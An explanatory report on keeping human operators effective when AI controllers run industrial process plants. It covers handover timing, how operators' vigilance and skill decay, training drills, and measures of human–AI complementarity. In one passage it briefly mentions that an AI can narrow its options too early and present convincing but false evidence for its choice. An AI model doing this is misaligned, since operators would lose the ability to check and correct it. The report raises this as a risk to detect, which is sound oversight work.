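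A stronger check, though it takes time, is to run each proposed move through a simulator first. This suits problems where ordinary software can test an answer that it could not have found itself.

The timber-kiln trial suggests that a drifting sensor can go undetected by all of these monitors, so at least one condition in the envelope should use an independent measurement, such as the agreement between the column's two thermometers.

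### An accident in Nanjing

A plant in Nanjing, China, cools air to between −170°C and −190°C and separates it into oxygen, nitrogen and argon. When its main customer, a steelworks, needs more or less oxygen, the plant has 20 minutes to change its output by 5%. Doing this by hand takes an operator 80 to 100 adjustments, or one every 12 to 15 seconds, so the plant uses a model-predictive controller while the operator supervises.

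Yang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow operator*, reconstruct an accident that began when one of the controller's key measurements read about 2.6% too low. The controller made wrong moves in response, and nitrogen began to block the columns that purify argon. The operators did not recognise the moves as abnormal and switched the controller off only when an indicator of the blockage fell below 97% and set off an alarm. Their manual control was then slow and inefficient, and the indicator fell below 92%, the level at which production must stop immediately. The accident lasted six hours, wasted a large amount of argon and seriously disrupted steel production.

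The alarm worked, but it came late and left the operators with one of the most demanding manual jobs in the plant at a particularly bad time. Slow responses are common in process accidents. In an earlier analysis that Yang and colleagues cite, 40% of the human errors were failures to act and 31% were delays. In 24%, the operator's action made things worse.

### From the alert to the plant's response

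A handover has six steps. A monitor detects a lapse, an alert reaches the operator, she understands the situation, she chooses a response, she carries it out, and the plant responds.

Detection takes time because a monitor that reacted to every odd reading would trigger constantly. Engineers might have it wait until a reading has stayed out of range for a minute. The alert should then tell the operator which condition is no longer met, who has control now, what the AI changed in the last hour and how long she has to respond. In Nanjing, a list of the controller's recent changes might have helped the operators more than the alarm did.

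Understanding the situation is often the slowest step. Adelard distinguishes between suspecting that something may be wrong, realising that there is an error, explaining the error, controlling its effects and correcting it. An operator can often control the effects before she can explain the error. For example, she can stop a temperature rise by cutting the feed without knowing which sensor failed. Procedures should therefore give her a first action that is safe whatever the cause, and leave the diagnosis for later.

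When she takes over, the controls should not jump. Suppose the AI is holding a steam valve 62% open while the manual setting still stands at 50% from last week. Without precautions, the valve would close by 12 points the moment she switched to manual. Control systems prevent this by making the inactive setting follow the active one. The same care applies on the way back. The output of a basic controller is roughly

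u = K × e + I

where e is the present error, K is the strength of the response and I is a sum built up from past errors. At the switch to automatic, the software sets I to u_now − K × e, so that the first automatic output equals the last manual one. The AI also has to plan from the present setpoints. If the operator has raised the column to 149.5°C, the AI should go back to 148°C in its usual half-degree moves.

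A smooth transfer of control can hide a problem in the equipment. If the AI has been steadily opening a cooling valve to compensate for a failing pump, the operator may take over when the valve is already 97% open and can add almost no more cooling. The alert should show how much further each valve can be adjusted.

How the AI behaves until a person takes over should depend on the reason for the handover. If the feed is approaching the edge of the tested range, the AI can keep control for a few more minutes, as a Level 3 automated car does. If its inputs or outputs are suspect, it should stop at once, because any further move may do more harm. The basic controllers can then return to an earlier set of setpoints that engineers have judged safe, or hold the last ones if none of them is the mistake.

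The operator may also be away from the screen. If she has not acknowledged the alert after a minute or two, the system can call a second operator or the shift supervisor. If no one responds, it needs a fallback that works without anyone, such as cutting the feed to a low, stable rate. The safety instrumented system should not be that fallback, because it exists for cases in which everything else has failed. A plant that relies on it for ordinary handovers loses a layer of protection.

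### A time budget

Suppose an AI controls the cooling of a reactor on the refinery site. The safety system automatically shuts down, or trips, the reactor at 6 degrees above the edge of the AI's envelope. After a cooling fault, the temperature rises by 0.5 degrees a minute, so it takes 6 / 0.5 = 12 minutes to go from the edge to the trip.

| Step | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor detects the lapse | 1 | 1 |
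| Alert reaches the operator | 1 | 2 |
| Operator grasps the situation | 4 | 6 |
| Operator chooses a response | 2 | 8 |
| Operator carries it out | 1 | 9 |
| Temperature stops rising | 4 | 13 |

The steps need 13 minutes, so the reactor trips a minute too early. In general, the distance D between the edge and the trip has to satisfy

D ≥ r × T

where r is the rate of the rise and T is the total time. Here r × T is 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 degrees. Either the edge moves to 6.5 degrees from the trip, which costs the plant some of its operating range, or the fallback has to be automatic.

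Even 6.5 degrees leaves no margin. If the temperature rises by 0.8 degrees a minute, the same 13 minutes require 10.4 degrees. If the operator needs nine minutes to understand the situation instead of four, the response takes 18 minutes and requires 9 degrees even at the original rate. Engineers should therefore plan for a fast rise and a slow response, because a plan based on averages will fail in many of the cases that matter.

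One operator may also face two handovers at once, since a dip in the power supply can upset several units together. If she handles two identical reactors in turn, she can't start on the second until she has understood the problem in the first, chosen a response and acted. That adds 7 minutes, so the second reactor needs a margin of 20 minutes, or 10 degrees. A plant owner who gives each operator more units to supervise may have to narrow each unit's operating envelope.

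An automatic fallback can act when the operator would be too late. If a feed cut takes four minutes to stop the rise, it must start by minute 8, its Last Time To Decide. The operator would not finish acting until minute 9, even if everything went to plan. The system can still give her until minute 7, say, to choose something less drastic, and cut the feed if she hasn't acted by then.

### Experiments on taking over

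The times in the table are guesses until someone measures them. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, had 92 people run a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In one scenario, a tank's automatic pressure control failed and the participants had to take over by hand. The researchers timed how long each person took to switch to manual, finish adjusting the valve and clear the alarm. A plant owner could use such measurements to fill in a time budget, because they separate the operator's delay from the plant's.

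The times would be an unreliable guide to a real shift, because most participants were chemical engineering students and their average age was 25. The controller that failed in the experiment was an ordinary one, whereas an operator who takes over from an AI may also have to work out what its actions were meant to achieve.

In the hardest scenario in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), nobody in the control room could repair the fault, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while alarms flooded the screen. The operator adjusted the cooling water, found that this didn't work and called the supervisor, who said the job needed a field operator. The time allowed for a response has to include those calls and the walk to the equipment. At 0.5 degrees a minute, the temperature would rise 9 degrees in 18 minutes unless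 the operator could slow the rise.

Many researchers expect automation to improve routine work but make failures worse, because people lose track of the process. They call this the lumberjack effect, since a taller tree falls harder. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the effect with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. They did not find the expected loss of performance when the automation failed, and the crews' situational awareness rose as automation increased.

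Other researchers dispute that conclusion, arguing that the experiment used an unsuitable kind of automation, did not measure routine performance and may have been too small to detect the effect. They add that the operators' own ratings were evidence for the effect. The study is still a good reason to be careful about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to trained crews. But it provides much less support for assuming that a refinery's operators will take over well from an optimiser, which does a different job from the automation in the simulator.

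*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study of missed failures and false alarms, which found that automation may be better at handling a failure when time is short, while a person should take over in most other cases. The time budget supports the same division of control, and also lets engineers work out how little time counts as "short" for a particular reactor.

According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), drivers react more slowly to trouble after a period of automated driving, especially if they are tired or distracted. In one study, 75% of participants could not keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning. Explicit requests to take over helped, particularly those that combined different kinds of signal, such as sound and light.

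That percentage is weak evidence about control rooms. Operators have minutes rather than seconds to respond, along with colleagues and specialised training. But a driver can usually see the danger through the windscreen, while an operator may be looking at hundreds of measurements, none of which points to the fault. The advice against silent disconnection probably applies to control rooms too, because an operator who thinks the AI still has control has no reason to act.

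### Early warnings at Port Arthur

Operators can also gain time if a warning comes before the process reaches a limit. TotalEnergies, the French oil company, has been trying this with Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. The tool covers a delayed coker, a unit that uses heat to crack heavy oil into lighter products. Honeywell (2025) reported that the tool had forecast five potential events, an average of 12 minutes before an alarm.

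The five events were dips in steam pressure, according to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025). Such dips could stop a steam-driven compressor, shutting down the unit and sending gas to the flare. With enough notice, operators could cut steam to less important equipment and keep the compressor running. The operators are in control throughout, so they don't have to take over an unfamiliar situation from the AI.

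Even when warnings average 12 minutes, some can come too late. Warnings of 4, 7, 12, 17 and 20 minutes have that average, but if cutting the steam takes ten minutes, two of the five are too short. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* gives a different average, 5–10 minutes, for the pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies together. In Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026), Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at Port Arthur, gives 10–18 minutes for the steam dips. The project's engineers had earlier said that windows of 15–25 minutes would be better.

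None of these accounts gives the number of false alarms or missed dips. TotalEnergies started the steam forecasts in May 2025, about six months before Honeywell's announcement. Over that period, five of 11 warnings would have been right if there was one false alarm a month, and five of 57 if there were two a week. Both rates are consistent with what Honeywell published, but operators would soon learn to ignore a system with two false alarms a week. Even if the tool missed no dips, five detections are too few to rule out a true detection rate as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence. Klein says that operators have acted on at least two of the alerts, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

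Missed events matter most for the time budget. For the reactor, a forecast that warns the operator 12 minutes before the edge of the envelope would double her available time to 24 minutes, and she needs only 13. If the forecast misses the event, she has only 12 minutes and the reactor trips. Engineers should therefore set the edge as if the forecast did not exist.

TotalEnergies' pilot included a model that predicted the level in the refinery's coke drums. The model was 75% accurate, but the refinery dropped it because the operators' decision to switch drums also depends on conditions outside the model's scope.

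### People as the emergency fallback

*AI Agents and Human Performance*, by the consultancy Human Reliability, describes people as a poor emergency fallback and calls this the "handback problem". An operator who has watched a system work well for months must suddenly diagnose a crisis, understand what the AI has done and correct it, with skills she may have lost. The consultancy cites the human factors researcher Peter Hancock, who says that if a system rarely needs a response, "people will rarely respond when required".

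Bye has the same worry about nuclear operators, and questions the assumption that they can still intervene after long periods of monitoring. He nevertheless wants people in the control loop, because some of the designers' assumptions will always prove wrong. Adelard gives the more practical reason that if a conventional system could do the AI's job, the plant would probably be using it already, so control is likely to pass to a person.

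Much of this disagreement goes away if engineers separate continuing a task from making the plant safe. A conventional controller may be unable to optimise a column, but it can hold the column steady or cut the feed. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, a 2020 paper on advanced reactors, describes software that predicts the highest fuel temperature over about the next 200 seconds and shuts the reactor down if it finds no available action that meets the safety criteria. The researchers tested it on a simulator, which they paused while the software calculated. A real reactor would keep running during the calculation, so engineers should include computing time in the response time they allow for.

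Automatic fallbacks should therefore cover every case in which the time available is too short for a person to respond. People can then decide what to do next, including whether to restart and when to give control back to the AI. Human Reliability also examines partial AI failures, including whether people would notice them and could carry on safely. An AI that loses control of one of its twelve setpoints may be more dangerous than one that stops completely, because the operator may not realise that she now has to control that setpoint herself.

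Some tasks have no good fallback of either kind. Halfway through a load change in Nanjing, holding the setpoints could leave the columns out of balance, while an operator who took over would have to make an adjustment every 12 to 15 seconds. The plant owner could allow 40 minutes for the change instead of 20, if the steelworks can accept the slower change, or have the operators do some load changes by hand to stay in practice. If neither is possible, the load change should be outside the AI's operating envelope, even if the AI normally handles it well.

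## Keeping operators attentive, sceptical and skilled

The operators in Nanjing were supervising their controller when it began to make wrong moves, but they didn't recognise them as abnormal until an alarm went off. They were not necessarily careless. Supervising a reliable machine weakens the attention, scepticism and skill that the job requires, and researchers have known this about process plants for more than forty years.

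### How oversight decays

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a plant partly because they consider operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. One of those tasks is checking that the automation is working.

Attention is the first of these to decline. Drawing on earlier vigilance experiments, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour, a small fraction of a twelve-hour shift. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Traditionally, operators had to log readings to stay attentive, but this doesn't help much because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An operator could record a column's temperature every hour for three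 months without noticing that the thermometer was drifting.

People also learn to stop checking a reliable system. Suppose one in 500 of the AI's recommendations is bad and each check takes two minutes. An operator who checks every recommendation then works for nearly 17 hours, on average, for each error she could find. Each time she finds nothing wrong, she can conclude, correctly, that she could have skipped that check. But her experience is good evidence of the AI's reliability on ordinary days and very little evidence of its reliability on the first day with a new crude.

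Even a diligent operator may have no proper way to check the computer's decisions. Bainbridge points out that a computer can weigh more measurements than a person can follow in real time, and can do so faster and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the plant owner bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

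Her understanding of the process fades as well. An operator running a column by hand keeps predictions and plans in her head, for example that a tank will be full by four o'clock and she should cut the feed at three. These take time to build up. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has been watching an AI run the column has less of this knowledge, so if she has to act quickly, she acts on very little information. She also finds it harder to recall how the process generally behaves, because people retrieve best what they use often. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, since people develop this knowledge by trying things and seeing what happens.

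Operators also lose manual skill without practice, including their judgement of how far and when to move a valve. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while beginners overshoot and make it oscillate. A veteran who has spent a year monitoring may perform like a beginner, and then have trouble telling whether a swing in temperature comes from the original fault or from her own last correction. She has to take over when the plant is already malfunctioning, which requires more skill than normal operation.

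Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Those operators may have kept their skills better by breaking the rules than colleagues who followed them.

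### What the experiments found

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. They automated a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies rules in place of a human expert), then made the system fail. Low awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was a shift from active to passive processing. People take in more of a situation when they have to work out an answer than when they read it off a screen.

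Following wrong advice is a different failure from being slow to take over. Automation bias causes two kinds of error: omissions, when a person misses a fault because the system didn't flag it, and commissions, when they act on a wrong recommendation. In laboratory experiments in Berlin, participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and researchers measured how thoroughly they checked its diagnoses against the system's own data. The results linked automation bias to reduced attention to that data, so people accept bad advice partly because they don't check it closely enough.

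*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that did different amounts of the work in a supervisory control task. People with the more automated aids performed better and found the work easier while the aid was available. They did worse when it failed and they had to work without it, and they showed more signs of having lost track of the situation.

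In another process-control simulation, participants got used to a diagnostic aid that was always right. The aid then disappeared for one group and gave a wrong answer to another. Both failures made diagnosis slower and less accurate, but the wrong answer reduced accuracy much more. A drill in which the AI only switches off therefore prepares operators for the easier case.

The best-known summary of such research is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with a higher result, −1 that it always went with a lower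 one, and 0 that there was no relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These are averages of rankings, so they show the direction of an effect but not its size. They also hide some disagreement. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* tested 30 people and found that more automation went with better awareness (+0.60) and a higher workload (+0.80), but made almost no difference after a failure.

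The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps to choose the action. Moving from the first kind to the second had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. In advisory mode, a system that recommends a setpoint is already the second, riskier kind, even though the operator has to approve every change. A display that compares the evidence for several options leaves more of the choice to the operator. The correlation calls for caution, however, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and both came from the Berlin laboratory.

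Plant operators may also differ from the people in these experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those tested military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured how people performed after a return to manual control, and it found no effect.

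Their own experiment with licensed nuclear crews also found no loss, but Wickens and colleagues object that it tested the wrong kind of failure. The automation guided crews through test procedures and kept working when a valve in the plant stuck. Good guidance could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. The awareness test is also open to question. It checked whether crews knew which measurements mattered, but a well-trained operator may know this without knowing the current readings. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe used expert participants and three realistic levels of automation in a complex control simulation, and the results supported some of the laboratory findings.

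The decay seems real, but nobody knows how severe it is in an experienced refinery crew. Most of this research predates modern AI, and recent control-room studies do little to fill the gap. Even the 2025 formaldehyde-plant experiment used an ordinary controller. The truck technicians in the maintenance study show that experienced people don't always defer to a machine. This evidence is enough to justify cheap countermeasures, but a plant owner should test expensive ones before adopting them.

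### From a vague doubt to a repaired fault

When the AI goes wrong, someone has to notice, tell the right person, find the cause and fix it. Adelard breaks this process into stages and recommends using them to work out what operators need from the system. The table applies the stages to the column with the drifting thermometer, which reads 148°C when the true temperature is 146.5°C.

| Stage | What happens at the column | What the operator needs |
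|---|---|---|
| Problem detection | Steam use looks low for the stated temperature | Related measurements on one screen, next to the AI's predictions |
| Problem indication | She asks the control engineer to look into it | A quick way to send a doubt along with the current readings |
| Error detection | A laboratory sample shows more than 1.1% impurity | A measurement that doesn't depend on the thermometer |
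| Error indication | She reports the bad product to people who can act on it | A log that shows who is now dealing with the problem |
| Error explanation | A technician finds that the thermometer reads 1.5 degrees high | A history of the AI's moves and the data behind each one |
| Error control | She takes over the column and sends the product to a separate tank | Controls for stopping the AI and changing its settings |
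| Error correction | The technician recalibrates the thermometer, and engineers add a check against a second one | A record that stays open until someone has tested the repair |

These stages can come in a different order, as they often do in a handover.

The first stage is the most fragile. According to Adelard, it depends greatly on the operator's experience, and operators should challenge the system whenever they feel it necessary, even if the investigation finds nothing wrong. If an operator raises two doubts a week and each takes an engineer an hour to investigate, the plant spends about 100 engineer-hours a year, mostly on false alarms. Preventing a single day of spoiled product, at 40,000 euros, would cover the cost of those hours several times over. But operators will soon raise fewer doubts if engineers respond impatiently.

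The two reporting stages are easy to forget because software designers tend to think of one person at one screen. A night operator may suspect the thermometer while the engineer is asleep, then go home at six. Unless the night operator records the doubt where the day operator will see it, the day operator has to start again. Adelard also wants the operator and the system to use the same terms, so that if an operator reports a problem with "the bottom thermometer", the AI's log calls it that too.

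How well operators can investigate a fault depends on how long the plant keeps its records. The Petromidia refinery in Romania used to keep its alarm and event records for only four or five days, so a fault that occurred once a fortnight would never have appeared in them twice. The refinery now keeps them for nearly two months.

### Thinking before agreeing

An operator who notes her own choice before seeing the AI's has to think about the column, and any difference between the two gives her something specific to investigate. The meta-analysis indirectly supports this practice, because it suggests that people who still choose actions cope better when the automation fails. But Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment in which computer support made performance worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added work.

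Having operators decide before they see the AI's proposal takes too long to do every time. If a proposal arrives every five minutes and each decision takes 90 seconds, this would take 3.6 hours of a twelve-hour shift. Doing it for only five decisions would take less than eight minutes. A plant could keep the practice for decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, plus a few ordinary ones chosen at random. The maintenance planner can do it too, by writing "overhaul" or "wait" next to a few vibration trends before he opens the AI's draft work orders.

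Showing the AI's reasons helps people catch errors only when the reasons contain something they can check. Suppose the AI recommends cooling the column because the impurity is 0.6%. An operator who has just seen a laboratory result of 0.8% knows that the advice rests on a wrong number. If the screen instead shows that feed temperature contributed 31% to the recommendation, the explanation looks thorough, but she has nothing to check it against.

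Adelard considers an explanation appropriate only if it is correct and the operator can understand it. It doubts current explanation methods, but less so for models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. Human Reliability warns that an AI can narrow the options too early and then produce convincing but false evidence for its choice. These are expert judgements rather than experimental results. Adelard's topics for future research include better ways, besides explanations, for operators to detect AI errors.

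A plant can run its own test of the explanations by showing operators old recommendations, some of them wrong, with and without the explanations. If operators reject more of the wrong recommendations when they see the explanations, and still accept the good ones, the explanations help them detect errors. If they accept more of both, the explanations have only made the AI more persuasive.

Bainbridge suggested going further and having the computer make decisions at a speed and by methods the operator can follow, even when this is less efficient. If a simpler model saved 20 euros an hour on the column instead of 24, the plant would forgo 32,000 euros in savings over 8,000 hours. That loss might be acceptable where a wrong setting could do serious damage, but it is hard to justify when the model is only reducing steam use.

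A track record shows uncertainty in a form that is easier to interpret than a raw confidence score. An operator who reads "Of the last 40 recommendations at this feed rate, 37 had the predicted effect" knows roughly how much to worry, and if she reads "no earlier cases with this crude", she knows where to direct her attention. Adding a track record takes little extra work once the plant is recording results, although its effect on operators still needs testing.

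### Practising for failure

Experiencing an automation failure teaches people more than hearing that one might happen, but the lesson may apply only to the kind of failure they saw. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the system miss faults, while the others only heard that it could fail. Those who had seen misses relied less blindly on the alarms and made fewer errors of omission, but they were no better at checking the system's diagnoses or rejecting wrong ones.

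The experiment was small and took place in a laboratory, but its result is a reason to include several kinds of failure in training. An operator who has practised with an alarm that fails to sound may still accept a confident diagnosis of a fault in the wrong pump. The obvious next step is to show operators some wrong diagnoses too, though this experiment didn't test that.

Replaying old cases away from the live controls can keep operators alert without the problems of planting errors in the live system. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise the computer's failure rate artificially because operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors could also outnumber real ones. If one recommendation in 500 is really bad, an operator who sees 144 in a shift meets a real error about every three or four shifts. Adding one planted error per shift would make nearly 80% of the errors she meets fake.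 She would then be right to assume that anything strange was a test, which is a dangerous habit in a refinery. The planted errors would also need their own safeguard in case she approved one.

Periods of manual operation maintain several abilities at once. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Running the column by hand for an hour in each of the day's two shifts would cost about 16,000 euros a year if the plant lost the AI's whole saving of 24 euros an hour during that time. Five operators sharing the work would each get about 130 hours of practice a year. They would also know the state of the column better for the rest of the shift, and the plant would regularly test whether the transfer of control works.

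The argument is strong, but Bainbridge proposed it without testing it. Manual control carries its own risks, so the operator should practise when the column is steady and no crew is working on it. This practice teaches her to run a steady column, which is only part of what she needs in an emergency.

Simulators can supply the rest. Bainbridge thinks a very primitive one is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process. Practising fast, accurate reactions takes a high-fidelity simulator, which costs much more. Still pictures of a control panel can teach people to recognise some faults, but not a fault that shows only as a change over time. To learn to recognise the drifting thermometer, a trainee would have to watch the steam flow fall while the temperature reading stayed flat.

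Simulators can't include faults that nobody has thought of, but trainers can use faults that are new to the trainee and reward her for how she investigates them. Adelard also recommends that operators learn about data and the ways AI systems fail. At the column, this could be as basic as knowing that the AI and the temperature alarm use the same thermometer. Drilling operators in procedures is not enough, because they are there partly to cope when the procedures don't fit.

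The savings from automation help pay for this training, but they also make it easier to neglect. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because they rarely need a person to step in. Operators get regular practice at handling failures when the AI fails every week, but not when it rarely fails.

### How much one person can watch

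The experiments don't show how many units one operator can supervise, but a plant can make a rough estimate from its own work. If each AI-run unit needs ten minutes of real checking an hour, and permits, calls and other duties take another 25 minutes, an operator with three units has five minutes to spare. With four units, she is five minutes short even when nothing goes wrong. More automation may not make up the difference. In the meta-analysis, it was associated with only slightly lower workload, and in two of the 12 experiments people found the work considerably harder.

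Giving an operator too little to do is also a risk. Human Reliability lists boredom and underload among the causes of poor monitoring, so a single quiet column may be a worse assignment than two with some manual work. Bainbridge cites a preliminary study in which operators with varied activities and good control over the process felt a greater sense of achievement. This finding was only a correlation, but it fits the rest of the evidence. Limiting the number of units per operator is probably the most expensive countermeasure, because staffing one more position around the clock takes about five people.

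Reducing alarms can free some of an operator's attention. EEMUA 191, a guideline from an association of equipment users, recommends no more than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady operation. That limit equals 72 alarms in a twelve-hour shift, or 4,320 per operator position in a 30-day month.

The alarm system at the Petromidia refinery used to produce more than two million alarms a month, about 46 a minute. After a project with the automation supplier Emerson, it produced fewer than 50,000 a month, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol’s Petromidia refinery*. Engineers looked for alarms that sounded constantly, stayed on during normal operation or switched rapidly on and off. They then checked proposed changes to limits, priorities and suppression rules against plant data, including data from start-ups and disturbances.

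Both figures come from Emerson, which says that the refinery now meets the guideline. Meeting it with just under 50,000 alarms a month would require about a dozen operator positions sharing the alarms equally, which is plausible for a large refinery. The average could still hide a burst of 300 alarms in ten minutes, which would overwhelm an operator but add only 0.6% to the monthly total. The figures also count alarms, not the faults that operators noticed, so they don't show that oversight improved. It very likely did, since nobody can respond sensibly to 46 alarms a minute, but the engineers could also have suppressed an alarm that an operator will later need.

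Petromidia's operators also no longer adjust temperatures, pressures and flows by hand. They set the product qualities they want, and the advanced process control calculates the unit settings every minute. The refinery's parent company puts the benefit at more than 2.5 million dollars in 2025. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms at least get plenty of practice in thinking about the process. That practice doesn't justify bringing back two million alarms, but a control room with few alarms and few adjustments needs another way to keep its operators involved.

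### An active shift, hour by hour

The column operator's twelve-hour day shift, starting at 6 a.m., might look like this. The times are illustrative, and she spends the rest of the shift on other units, alarms, calls and breaks.

| Time | What she does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Looks through the night's trends and writes down what she expects the column to do by noon | 15 |
| 07:00 | Compares the morning's laboratory sample with the AI's prediction | 10 |
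| 08:00 | Goes through the day's work permits and restricts the AI where crews will be working | 15 |
| 09:00 | Makes her own choice on a few important decisions before seeing the AI's | 10 |
| 10:00 | Runs the column by hand | 60 |
| 11:00 | Gives control back and follows the AI's first moves | 10 |
| 12:00 | Compares the column with her prediction from six o'clock, then hands over the screen for lunch | 10 |
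| 13:00 | Adds up the AI's moves since the morning and checks how far each valve can still open | 10 |
| 14:00 | Asks a field operator to read a gauge on the column and compares it with the screen | 10 |
| 15:00 | Works through three old cases on a simulator, at least one with wrong advice | 20 |
| 16:00 | Follows up one thing that didn't look right | 15 |
| 17:00 | Writes up overrides, open doubts and any limits she has changed | 10 |
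| 17:45 | Talks the next operator through the state of the column | 15 |

This adds up to three and a half hours, nearly 30% of the shift. The simulator cases and the permits would cover several units at once, but operators would have to repeat most of the other tasks for each unit. A plant owner who finds this too much can cut the manual hour to once a week or split the checks among operators, but should then expect less from the people on shift.

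Every task in the table requires the operator to do more than watch the screen. Most produce an answer that can turn out to be wrong, which the old hourly log did not. An operator who predicts at six that the impurity will be 0.8% at noon has a reason to care when the laboratory reports 1.0%, because she may have misjudged the column or something may be wrong with it.

On the night shift, the laboratory may be closed and fewer people are available to take readings. Operators could move the manual hour to the quietest part of the night, when it is hardest to stay attentive, provided enough colleagues are on site to help if something goes wrong. Tired people make more mistakes at the controls, so a plant should try this first on a unit where mistakes do little harm.

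Any such timetable can become a box-ticking exercise. Human Reliability describes intensive-care nurses who sometimes gave patients urgent medicine without a prescription when no doctor was available. The nurses wouldn't let designers build this workaround into a new system because they expected managers to ban it. Operators have workarounds too. If nobody outside is ever free to read the gauge at two o'clock, the operator should be able to say so without getting into trouble. Otherwise she may copy the number from the screen, and the plant will rely on a check that isn't being done.

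## Measuring whether people and AI decide better together

An operator's approval rate is the easiest measure of her oversight to collect, since the software logs every acceptance and refusal. But it is close to useless because it doesn't show whether she rejected the right recommendations. Suppose an AI gives the day and night operators 1,000 recommendations each, and 20 in each set are wrong. Both operators reject ten, so both have a 99% approval rate. The day operator rejects four wrong recommendations and six good ones, so 16 errors go through and the plant loses six good changes. That makes 22 mistakes, compared with 20 if the AI had acted alone. The night operator rejects only wrong recommendations, which leaves ten mistakes.

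| | Day operator | Night operator |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Share of wrong recommendations caught | 20% (4 of 20) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| Share of right recommendations rejected | 0.6% (6 of 980) | 0% |
| Mistakes left | 22 | 10 |

The day operator caught twenty times as many wrong recommendations as she would have by refusing ten at random, which would have caught 0.2 on average. She still added mistakes, because good recommendations outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, which makes it easy to reject a good one by mistake.

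A rise in the approval rate is as ambiguous as the drop in manual interventions at Fadhili, because the operators may have stopped checking.

### Better than the person, or better than both

Complementarity means that a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone. The night operator and the AI together beat the AI alone, but they must also beat the operator alone. If she would have made only eight mistakes in a thousand decisions by herself, the plant would do better without the AI.

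Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish "human augmentation", where the pair outperforms the person alone, from "human–AI synergy" (also called complementarity), where the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI performs better than the person. As Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the person can then improve their score by always following the AI's advice, which raises the question of why they are involved.

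If the law or a safety rule forbids the AI to act alone, the plant can only choose between an operator with the AI and an operator without it. The right test is then augmentation, meaning whether the operator decides better with the AI than without it. For a column where closed-loop mode is allowed, the plant owner should apply the stricter test of whether the operator and the AI together also decide better than the AI alone.

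Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of 5,126 papers, they kept the 74 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means one side did better by half a standard deviation.

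| Comparison | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … in tasks that create open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| … when the person was stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … when the AI was stronger than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

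On average, AI helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in tasks that involve choosing from a fixed set of options, and accepting or rejecting a setpoint is a task of this kind.

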